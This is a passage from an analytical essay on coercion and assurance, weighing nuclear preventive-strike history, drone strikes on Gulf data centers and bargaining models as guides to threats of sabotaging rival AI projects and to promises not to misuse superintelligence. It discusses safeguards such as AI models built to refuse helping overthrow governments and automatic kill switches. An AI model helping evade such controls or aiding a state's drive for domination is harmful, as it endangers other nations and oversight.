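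Fear of the consequences seems to have mattered in several of these cases. Yet Fuhrmann and Kreps's 2009 discussion paper, an earlier version of their study, found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor condemnation deterred states from attacking. These findings may be compatible, because the data include serious plans as well as strikes. A frightened government may plan an attack regardless of the consequences and then be deterred from carrying it out. An analysis that treats planning and striking as the same outcome would miss this.

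The data are also weak evidence of how often threats work, because they leave out states that never started a nuclear program for fear of attack.

### The United States and China, 1963–64

President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". Declassified records in Burr and Richelson (2000), *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, show that his government looked hard for a way to prevent it. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options that included sabotage by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, a blockade, air raids and a tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, considered open force unrealistic. China might retaliate, and if it signed a test ban under pressure, it might not comply.

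LeMay thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that having the bomb would make China more restrained. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men so far inland would simply be shot down.

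Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was the first civilian official to analyze in detail what an attack on China's nuclear facilities would achieve, and he did so in two studies. In October 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power, because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he estimated that destroying the facilities would delay the program by perhaps four or five years. He added that American intelligence might not know all the targets, that China would probably rebuild underground, and that it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

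Kennedy thought the loss from inaction would be enormous. Johnson thought it would be modest and doubted that an attack would work for long, so he considered even a small risk of war too much. The same considerations determine whether a threat to sabotage an AI project is believable.

The administration also considered threatening China in public. In early September 1964 William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, suggested that the secretary of state hint at preventive action in a speech. Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil an attack, frighten other countries and give Beijing a justification for its bomb. On September 15 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that letting China test a weapon was better than attacking it unprovoked, and he approved the decision the same day. They still wanted to sound out Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest.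 China tested its bomb on October 16.

The United States therefore never made a clear threat that China could believe or doubt, though it did send hints. Kennedy spoke publicly in August 1963 of taking steps to reduce the prospect of a nuclear China, and the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote that the president's inner circle had agreed in principle to prevent it by any means. Anyone in Beijing who believed Alsop would have overestimated the danger, but an accurate estimate was hardly possible in 1963 because the American government had not decided what to do.

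An attack might also have missed the most important target. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, and in August 1964 it thought a test unlikely before the end of the year. But the bomb used enriched uranium, which a plant at Lanzhou had been producing since January. Johnson had thought the plant might never be finished. A raid on only the suspected plutonium reactor at Baotou would have left China still able to build the bomb.

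Burr and Richelson judge that an American attack on China's nuclear program would have done far more harm than good. The episode is only a rough guide to a contest between near-equals, because China in 1964 was much weaker than the United States. The United States had less reason to fear retaliation than China would have today if it attacked an American data center. But American leaders also had less to fear from a Chinese bomb than a state would have from a rival about to gain permanent dominance.

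### Threatening a state that already has the bomb

In August 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed on their border, the Soviet Union threatened action against China's nuclear facilities. China had possessed nuclear weapons for five years. Its leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing that October, and their government opened border talks the same month. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow intended to attack. Even if the threat was a bluff, it seems to have brought China into negotiations over the border, but China did not stop building nuclear weapons.

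Fuhrmann cites this episode against the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who found preventive strikes on nuclear-armed states hard to imagine. Governments have considered such strikes several times, but Fuhrmann's survey includes only one that was carried out. In 1991, in the middle of a war, Iraq launched Scud missiles at the Israeli reactor at Dimona, and they landed nowhere near it. The scarcity of attacks on nuclear-armed states is the greatest weakness of the nuclear record as a guide to MAIM, whose main parties both have large nuclear arsenals.

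### Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel had given Washington plenty of warning. Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador to Israel, reported as early as July 1980 that Israel might strike first, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021). In a cable quoted in the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*, he wrote that talks under President Carter had left him with "no doubt" that Israel would destroy the reactor before it began operating. The raid still surprised Ronald Reagan, who had taken office that January.

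Iranian jets bombed Osirak in September 1980, which gave Iraq better evidence that the reactor was in danger than any warning could have. The damage was minor, and Iraq carried on with the reactor. Israel issued no public ultimatum telling Iraq what it would have to give up to be safe, so Israel's raid is not really a test of whether Iraq would have yielded to one.

The effect of the Osirak attack on Iraq's nuclear program is still disputed. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons program, which had not existed before, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

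Israel may also have misjudged the Osirak reactor. In the International Security policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer says that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain the expertise it would need if it later acquired a reactor better suited to making plutonium. American documents described in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021) suggest that the reactor's European builders had already secretly contained Iraq's ambitions. Israel still had grounds for suspicion, because India had used a civilian research reactor from Canada to prepare its first nuclear test, in 1974.

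How long a raid delays a program depends on how the target responds, as well as on how much work the raid destroys. Suppose a program needs 12 more years at its present pace and a raid adds 4 years of work. If the target keeps the same pace, the raid delays the bomb by 4 years. But if the target doubles its effort, it finishes the 16 years of work in 8 and has the bomb 4 years sooner than it would have without the raid. With these numbers, the raid backfires if the target increases its effort by more than a third.

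Nobody can calculate the net effect of Israel's raid on Iraq's reactor, because nobody knows whether Saddam Hussein would have started a weapons program without it. The raid did clearly benefit Israel in one way, when France, Iraq's most important supplier, refused to help Iraq's nuclear program afterward.

### Syria and Stuxnet

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to destroy it. Bush was confident that the U.S. Air Force could do so, but he thought that bombing a country "with no warning or announced justification" would cause a severe backlash. Israel then attacked without warning, so Syria had no threat to consider and no chance to comply.

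Syria bulldozed the ruins of the reactor and did not retaliate, and few foreign leaders condemned Israel. 19FortyFive, a commentary site, calls the operation a success and notes that nobody found plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, but the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very difficult anyway.

Braut-Hegghammer's brief gives a possible reason why some strikes work better than others. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find it too expensive to start again, while one that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has more reason to hurry. This explanation fits Syria but fits Iraq less well, because Iraq's program was also at an early stage in 1981 and the raid made Iraq more determined.

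Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz by making its centrifuges spin at damaging speeds. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel. Both governments had said they might use force against Iran's program, but neither had announced this weapon, which depended on secrecy. According to David Sanger of the New York Times, the worm's designers wanted the Iranians to blame the breakdowns on bad parts or their own incompetence. The attack could not signal resolve while this deception lasted.

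Outside analysts estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges after the Stuxnet worm attack. Sanger reported in 2012 that American officials thought the worm had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, but other experts thought the delay was much smaller because Iran's output of enriched uranium soon recovered. On either estimate, the worm delayed the program but did not persuade Iran to stop it.

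### Iran

By then American and Israeli leaders had been warning Iran for years. In 2012 Barack Obama said all options were on the table and that he did not bluff, while Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said nobody could safely wait much longer. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought that year that an attack was less likely than the press suggested, because Iran had spread its program over many sites, might have secret sites, and had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States.

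No attack on Iran's nuclear program came for 13 years. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran later went well beyond the limits. In 2024 Iran and Israel fired missiles at each other's territory, so they now had the history of violence that Fuhrmann and Kreps had found missing in 2012.

In March 2025 Donald Trump said there would be bombing if Iran did not make a deal. Israel attacked on June 13, two days before the next planned round of talks between Iran and the United States. American bombers struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan on June 22. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years.

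The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could not determine how long the attacks delayed Iran, because it lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent when Israel attacked, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then restricted inspections, and in November 2025 the agency reported that it still could not verify where the uranium was. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, before inspectors had accounted for it. Destroyed centrifuges are therefore a poor measure of how far Iran is from a bomb. If Iran kept the uranium and a small secret enrichment plant, the delay could be much shorter than the damage suggests.

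In June 2025, Iran defied the threats partly because it doubted them. The New York Times reported that senior Iranian officials did not expect an attack before the next round of talks and saw Israel's preparations as a bargaining tactic. Two decades of warnings without a strike may have encouraged this view. But Iran had gone to the expense of building Fordow inside a mountain, so its leaders seem to have taken the possibility of an attack seriously and misjudged its timing.

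Doubt is a much weaker explanation for 2026, because the United States had bombed Iran only eight months earlier and gathered large forces in the region before doing so again. Iran negotiated but did not give up enrichment, which it regards as a right. Its leaders may have thought that giving in would weaken them at home and invite further demands. They had also seen Israel attack during one set of negotiations. Suppose they thought an attack was 80 percent likely if they refused and 50 percent likely if they agreed. They would have believed the threat, but agreeing would have removed less than half of the danger.

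This interpretation is inferred from what Iran's leaders did, and no record of their private discussions confirms it. They may also have thought they could survive another bombing, or hoped for better terms. They could have had any of these motives without thinking that Trump was bluffing.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The war that began in February 2026 also brought the first major military attack on commercial data centers. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting.

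Cloud companies divide each region into several groups of data centers so that customers can keep working if one group fails. A few cheap drones disabled two of the three groups in the Emirates at once, which was more than this design could fully handle. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem reported disruption.

Later in March, Tasnim, a news agency close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published a list of possible targets in the region, including offices and data centers belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other American technology companies. After the March 1 strikes, the companies had little reason to doubt that Iran was able and willing to hit such buildings. It was much less clear what they could do to be spared, since they could not end the war or easily withdraw from the region or cancel their contracts with the American government.

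Amazon responded by advising customers to back up their data and move their work to other regions. That made the customers less vulnerable, but it was not a concession to Iran. There is no good evidence that the strikes or the list led the United States or the Gulf states to change their conduct of the war or their plans for AI.

Iran was not trying to slow AI development, and the facilities it damaged mainly served ordinary business customers in the region. Their owner could shift much of the work to data centers abroad within days or weeks. A company training an advanced model on one enormous cluster of chips might find this far harder, though it could resume from a saved copy of the model once it had enough chips elsewhere. Iran was also already at war, so it had less to lose by angering the United States than a government whose attack would start a war.

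## Why must a threat come with a believable promise?

The technology companies on Iran's list of targets had good reason to believe the threat, but they couldn't tell what would get them off the list. Such a threat gives the target no reason to change its behavior. Schelling's example is a gunman who warns that he will shoot if his victim takes one more step. The warning works only if the victim believes the gunman's promise, spoken or implied, not to shoot if he stands still. Political scientists call this promise an assurance. They paid assurances little attention during the Cold War, because neither superpower seemed likely to attack an opponent that had backed down and could still destroy it.

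### What compliance has to buy

The condition that applied to false alarms applies here too. If *h* and *f* are again the chances of harm after defiance and after compliance, *c* is the harm and *b* is what the target gives up by complying, then compliance pays only if

(*h* − *f*)*c* > *b*.

This time *f* also includes harm that the threatener inflicts on purpose, either by attacking anyway or by coming back with another demand.

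Raising *h* can make a threat less effective if *f* rises by more. Suppose *b* = 30, *c* = 100, *h* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.2. The target loses 30 by complying but avoids an expected loss of 40, so it complies. The threatener then moves an army to the border, which raises *h* to 0.8. But the army could just as easily attack a target that had given in, so *f* rises to 0.55. Complying now avoids an expected loss of only 25, so the target defies the threat even though it believes it more than before.

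In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma and illustrates it with attempts to stop the nuclear programs of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He finds that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time.

In the entry game, nobody believed the chain store's threat because it would not fight even if the competitor entered. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, describes the opposite failure. If the United States stood to gain from invading Iraq whether or not Iraq cooperated with weapons inspectors, Iraq would expect an invasion either way and might as well obstruct the inspectors. There is some evidence that Iraqi leaders thought this way. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, cite the foreign minister Tariq Aziz, who complained to inspectors that even full compliance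 would not guarantee Iraq against another attack. But they also mention evidence that Saddam Hussein expected other powers to restrain the United States, which would mean he doubted the threat too.

Later targets of threats remember what happened to Libya's Muammar Gaddafi. In 2003 he gave up a fledgling nuclear program after repeatedly seeking and receiving assurances that Washington would not press for his removal. In 2011 NATO-backed rebels overthrew and killed him. When the American national security adviser John Bolton proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, Kim Jong Un had an obvious reason to refuse.

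### When threats can do without promises

Many disputes need no special assurance. In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Kydd and McManus (2017) built a model in which a state can use threats or assurances. Threats are widely useful because both sides usually prefer a range of settlements to war, and a threat helps a state get a better one. The target doesn't have to trust the threatener then, because the threatener already prefers the settlement to fighting. Assurances become necessary when war would otherwise follow, either because the two sides place too little value on a compromise or because the balance of power is shifting.

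Kydd and McManus also discuss false assurances, partly through the Sudetenland crisis of 1938. Hitler said that this region of Czechoslovakia was his last territorial demand in Europe, and Britain and France let him have it. Six months later, German troops occupied Prague. The false promise gained Hitler the region without a war, but it left his later promises with almost no credibility.

According to Cebul and colleagues, leaders in the model keep their public assurances because breaking them would lose them support at home. This loss of support is an audience cost for breaking a promise rather than for failing to carry out a threat, and the survey by Levy and colleagues suggests it is the weaker of the two.

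### Why strength can work against the strong

In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded territory from Finland, a far weaker country, to protect Leningrad from a German attack. Stalin wanted a naval base at Hanko, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border on the Karelian Isthmus. Sechser recounts in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* how Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and asked, island by island, what the Finns might give up. The Finns refused. The Soviet Union invaded on November 30, lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers, and gained more land than it had asked for.

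*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) suggests that a small state may refuse a demand and fight a war it will probably lose because giving in would make it look weak and invite further demands. A threatener could make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that powerful threateners tend to underestimate how much compensation the target needs.

Debs thinks this argument assumes, for no clear reason, that the weaker side expects more future disputes than the stronger side does. Suppose giving in now would reveal a weakness that would make the target lose 20 if a second dispute arises. If both sides think a second dispute is 50 percent likely, the target needs 10 in compensation. The threatener can ask for 10 less today because it expects to recover the same amount later, so there is no war. But if the target thinks a second dispute is 50 percent likely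 and the threatener thinks it is only 10 percent likely, the threatener offers 2, the target refuses, and their disagreement about the future leads to war. In Debs's own model, power imbalance causes war for a different reason. A strong state makes a harsh demand because it hopes to crush its opponent in the first battle and never have to make concessions.

His objection works when the threatener can pay the target in advance. It is weaker when the concession itself leaves the target unable to resist the next demand, as surrendering a fortress or nuclear program might.

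Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation: a target that doesn't care about looking tough may still refuse because it expects the threatener to keep pushing whatever it does. To test how power affects that expectation, they asked 1,028 Americans in March 2018 to advise a fictional president on a crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, and threatened to harass American forces nearby if the United States refused. The researchers varied which country was militarily superior in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands or had pressed Vietnam for more.

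| Effect on average answers | China stronger than the United States | China had kept its earlier agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | No clear effect |
| Belief that China would stop if the United States complied (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Greater power made China's threat more believable and its promise less so. The first effect was larger, so power still helped China get its way. Cebul and colleagues caution that this may not be true elsewhere. Their typical respondent thought the threat was about as likely to be real as not, so power could still make it more believable. When a target is already convinced that the threat is real, extra power can do little except make the promise less believable.

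A record of restraint made the promise more believable without weakening the threat, and respondents became about 13 percent less willing to resist. A reputation for restraint differs from Sartori's reputation for honesty, because a state can be caught bluffing and still have kept every agreement it signed. The effects were modest, though. The respondents were also members of the public, and the story they read told them plainly how China had treated Vietnam, while real governments have to interpret less clear records.

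The Korean War is an example. Thomas Christensen has argued that when American forces crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao became convinced that war was inevitable and dismissed later American promises of restraint. On this account, even believable American threats could no longer have kept China out, because Mao expected a war whether or not China held back.

### A promise the rising state would break

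A threatener's promise can fail even when neither side is uncertain about anything. Fearon's 1995 article identified this problem as a cause of war, alongside private information. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to be generous later, so its rival may prefer to fight before the balance shifts further.

Suppose two states share a prize worth 1 in every period, and each values the next period's income at 0.9 of this period's. The whole stream is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. War destroys a tenth of the prize, leaving 0.9 a period. If the states fight now, the declining state can expect 0.4 a period and the rising state 0.5. If they fight next period instead, the rising state is sure to win and receive the full 0.9 a period.

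For the declining state, war now is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. If it waits, the rising state can give it the entire prize today. From tomorrow on, however, the rising state will never accept less than the 0.9 it could get by fighting, so the declining state can count on at most 0.1 a period. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.9.

The declining state attacks, even though both sides know all the numbers and would do better by dividing the prize permanently. If the declining state got 0.45 of the prize and the rising state 0.55, their payoffs would be 4.5 and 5.5 instead of 4 and 5. The rising state would gladly promise this division now but would later break its promise. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that both sides know this, so a promise they would both welcome cannot keep the peace.

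Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the amount peace would save. A smaller shift need not cause war. If the rising state could secure only 0.6 a period after its rise, it could leave its rival 0.4. Peace would then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to the rival, more than war. With these numbers, war becomes unavoidable only if the rising state's share from fighting will exceed two thirds.

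Powell argues that several other supposed causes of war stem from the same inability to commit. Two states fighting over a holy site that they cannot divide could avoid a war by tossing a coin weighted by each side's chance of winning it, but the loser would refuse to hand over the site. Concessions can also create the problem when what a state gives up today makes it weaker in the next round.

In the example, a believable promise of a third of the prize in every later period would be enough to prevent the war (1 + 0.9 × 3.33 = 4). What could make that promise believable if the state making it will later be strong enough to ignore everyone?

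### Promising not to use superintelligence

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They don't assume that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that merely believes it is may be tempted to attack first.

They identify two obstacles to making a believable promise. The first is a power shift. A penalty that would restrain a government today may not restrain it later, because a country that AI has made enormously rich would hardly notice losing a sum that looks large now. The second, which they call type shift, is that a government's character may change. Signaling theory usually assumes that it is fixed, but presidents leave office, and people who acquire unprecedented power may change their minds about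 how to use it. If a preventive war would do the rival 20 units of harm and being trampled would do it 100, the rival does better to attack once it sees more than a 20 percent chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive. It may therefore attack even if it fully trusts the people now in charge.

Costly signals also work differently for promises than for threats. A resolved threatener will spend more than a bluffer to be believed, because being believed also saves it a war. With promises of restraint, an aggressive government will spend more than a restrained one. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 20 as well, and an aggressive American government expects to gain 40 by dominating others. A restrained government would spend up to 20 to avoid being attacked, while an aggressive one would spend up to 60 to avoid the war and be able to dominate others. The aggressive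 government will match anything the restrained one is willing to spend, so sunk costs and installment costs can't show which kind of government is making the promise.

Tying hands can still help, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds 40, because then even an aggressive government would do better to keep its word. The rival still can't tell which kind of government it faces, but it no longer needs to know. So large a penalty has no obvious source. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit, and other states could do little to punish a country that had grown more powerful than they were.

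A government might instead remove its own option to trample others, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to do this, or that refuse to help anyone do it. A rival that was sure of this would have nothing to fear. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply retrain it. The rival would also have to rule out secret systems. Even harmless-looking research could lead to a weapon that works without any AI, and an AI system bound by the guarantee might help design a successor that is not bound by it.

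Some weaker measures are available now. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave, appoint officials with a record of caution, and give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. The wording would matter. An unsuccessful 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat that involved "members of the armed forces" and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an attack by autonomous weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. New rules for AI weapons might also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were close.

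### Hostages, shields and kill switches

Patell and Guest also sketch three mechanisms that they consider speculative and that the United States would be very unlikely to accept today.

The first is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. If the third party returned the asset on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. The proposed asset is therefore AI chips, which the United States could house permanently in a country it does not control and keep using remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after an attack. A sufficiently powerful United States might take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time.

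The second mechanism is based on a weapon built so that it can only defend, which Eric Drexler called an active shield in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The shield would fire only after detecting an enemy attack. Both sides would have a motive to fool it, the owner by faking an attack and the enemy by hiding one. A simpler limit, such as making a missile disable itself when it enters a particular country's airspace, would be harder to fool. But the rival would gain little if the United States kept plenty of ordinary weapons too.

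Automatic degradation is close to a doomsday machine that harms only its owner. If sensors detected an American first strike, the system would lock or destroy important American assets, for instance by cutting the power to military data centers. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a loose precedent. Under it, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An error there would have reduced Iran's trade, but a forged signal to an automatic degradation system could disarm a country that had attacked nobody. A government would therefore want near certainty about the trigger before agreeing to such a system.

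### Doubt makes restraint easier

These demands are extreme because they rest on the assumption that a rival is sure the United States will gain the power to overwhelm it. Actual rivals are less sure, and may doubt that AI can give anyone such an advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the US government would use it to destroy them.

The rival's risk of being trampled is the product of three probabilities: that the advantage is possible, that the United States will get it if so, and that the United States will then act aggressively. In the example, the rival attacks if it puts this risk above 20 percent. If it were certain of the first two points, the United States would have to persuade it that the chance of American aggression was below 20 percent. If it gives each of the first two a 50 percent chance, their combined probability is 25 percent, and it will hold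 back as long as it puts the chance of aggression below 80 percent. A few modest measures might achieve that. Patell and Guest add that the rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise has to last only until then.

This advantage may not last. If progress in AI raised both of those 50 percent estimates to 90 percent, the United States would again have to bring the estimate of its aggression below about 25 percent. So a government that intends to show restraint has reason to start while its rivals are still skeptical.

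The same doubts weaken a threat of sabotage, because they give the saboteur less reason to risk a war. If the United States successfully reassured China, it would have less reason to fear Chinese sabotage, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would do less to slow the American project. People who want that project slowed for safety may not welcome the reassurance.

### The saboteur's own promise

A state that threatens sabotage must also convince its rival of a promise that it will not take the lead once the rival stops. Delaney expects that if China attacked American AI projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. He also thinks a Chinese government frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own development in return for an American slowdown.

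Sabotage must be much more likely to succeed to deter a target that doesn't believe the promise. In the earlier example, a state gave up racing for a prize of 100 and did permitted work worth 60 if sabotage was more than 30 percent likely to stop its project and would ruin the permitted work too. If there is also a one-in-four chance that the saboteur wins the race whenever the target is out of it, at a loss to the target of 100, complying is worth only 0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 100 = 20. Racing is worth 90 − 125*d*, where *d* is again the chance that sabotage succeeds, so the target now gives up only if *d* exceeds 56 percent. A saboteur with a 50 percent chance of success would therefore fail to deter this rival, though it would have succeeded if the rival had trusted it.

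Mutual vulnerability could partly replace trust. If each side can see and sabotage the other's project, a target that has stopped can respond when the saboteur speeds up, which gives the saboteur a reason to keep its promise. Unequal threats weaken this incentive. If China could follow American projects closely while hiding its own, the United States would have to rely on China's word. Inspections would help for the same reason they help to enforce a red line.

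Stopping also changes the balance of power. If the United States gave up a lead, China might catch up and then make further demands from a stronger position, as in the model of a rising state. A joint slowdown that kept the gap roughly the same would be easier for the United States to accept, but China would have to accept staying behind.

### Can rivals be trusted, and would they fight?

Patell and Guest quote Hendrycks and Khoja's view that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". Delaney nearly agrees. He notes that the United States has sometimes sought to overthrow governments that challenged its core interests, and he finds it hard to imagine how Washington could commit itself beforehand in a way that would still bind it once it had a decisive advantage. He suggests that American AI could be built to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any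 attempt to create a successor without that safeguard, but he doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint.

This pessimism seems justified for a rival that is certain of American dominance, and Patell and Guest largely concede this. But a rival deciding whether to attack weighs the risk of being dominated against the harm of a war, so even a partial assurance may be enough to dissuade it. Dominance may also be less tempting than it sounds. Delaney points out that a state able to defeat any opponent could still suffer heavily in doing so, for instance if a few Chinese nuclear weapons survived, and would lose the gains from trade.

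Other researchers think a preventive war over AI is unlikely in any case. Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak reach this conclusion in *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*, a 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Patell and Guest place them at the low end of a wide range of estimates, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end.

The nuclear record supports the lower estimates, since governments have often considered attacking a rival's nuclear program but have almost never attacked a state that already had nuclear weapons. This record is a less reliable guide if AI shifts power as fast as some people fear. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts between states as exceedingly rare, so history offers few examples of how a nuclear-armed state behaves when it expects to be helpless within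 a year or two.

How much restraint the United States should accept depends on which estimate of the risk of war is right. It would give up little by writing respect for sovereignty into a model's specification, and doing so could be worthwhile even if the risk is small. Leaving a large share of its AI chips in a foreign country as hostages would make sense only if American leaders thought an attack was a serious possibility.
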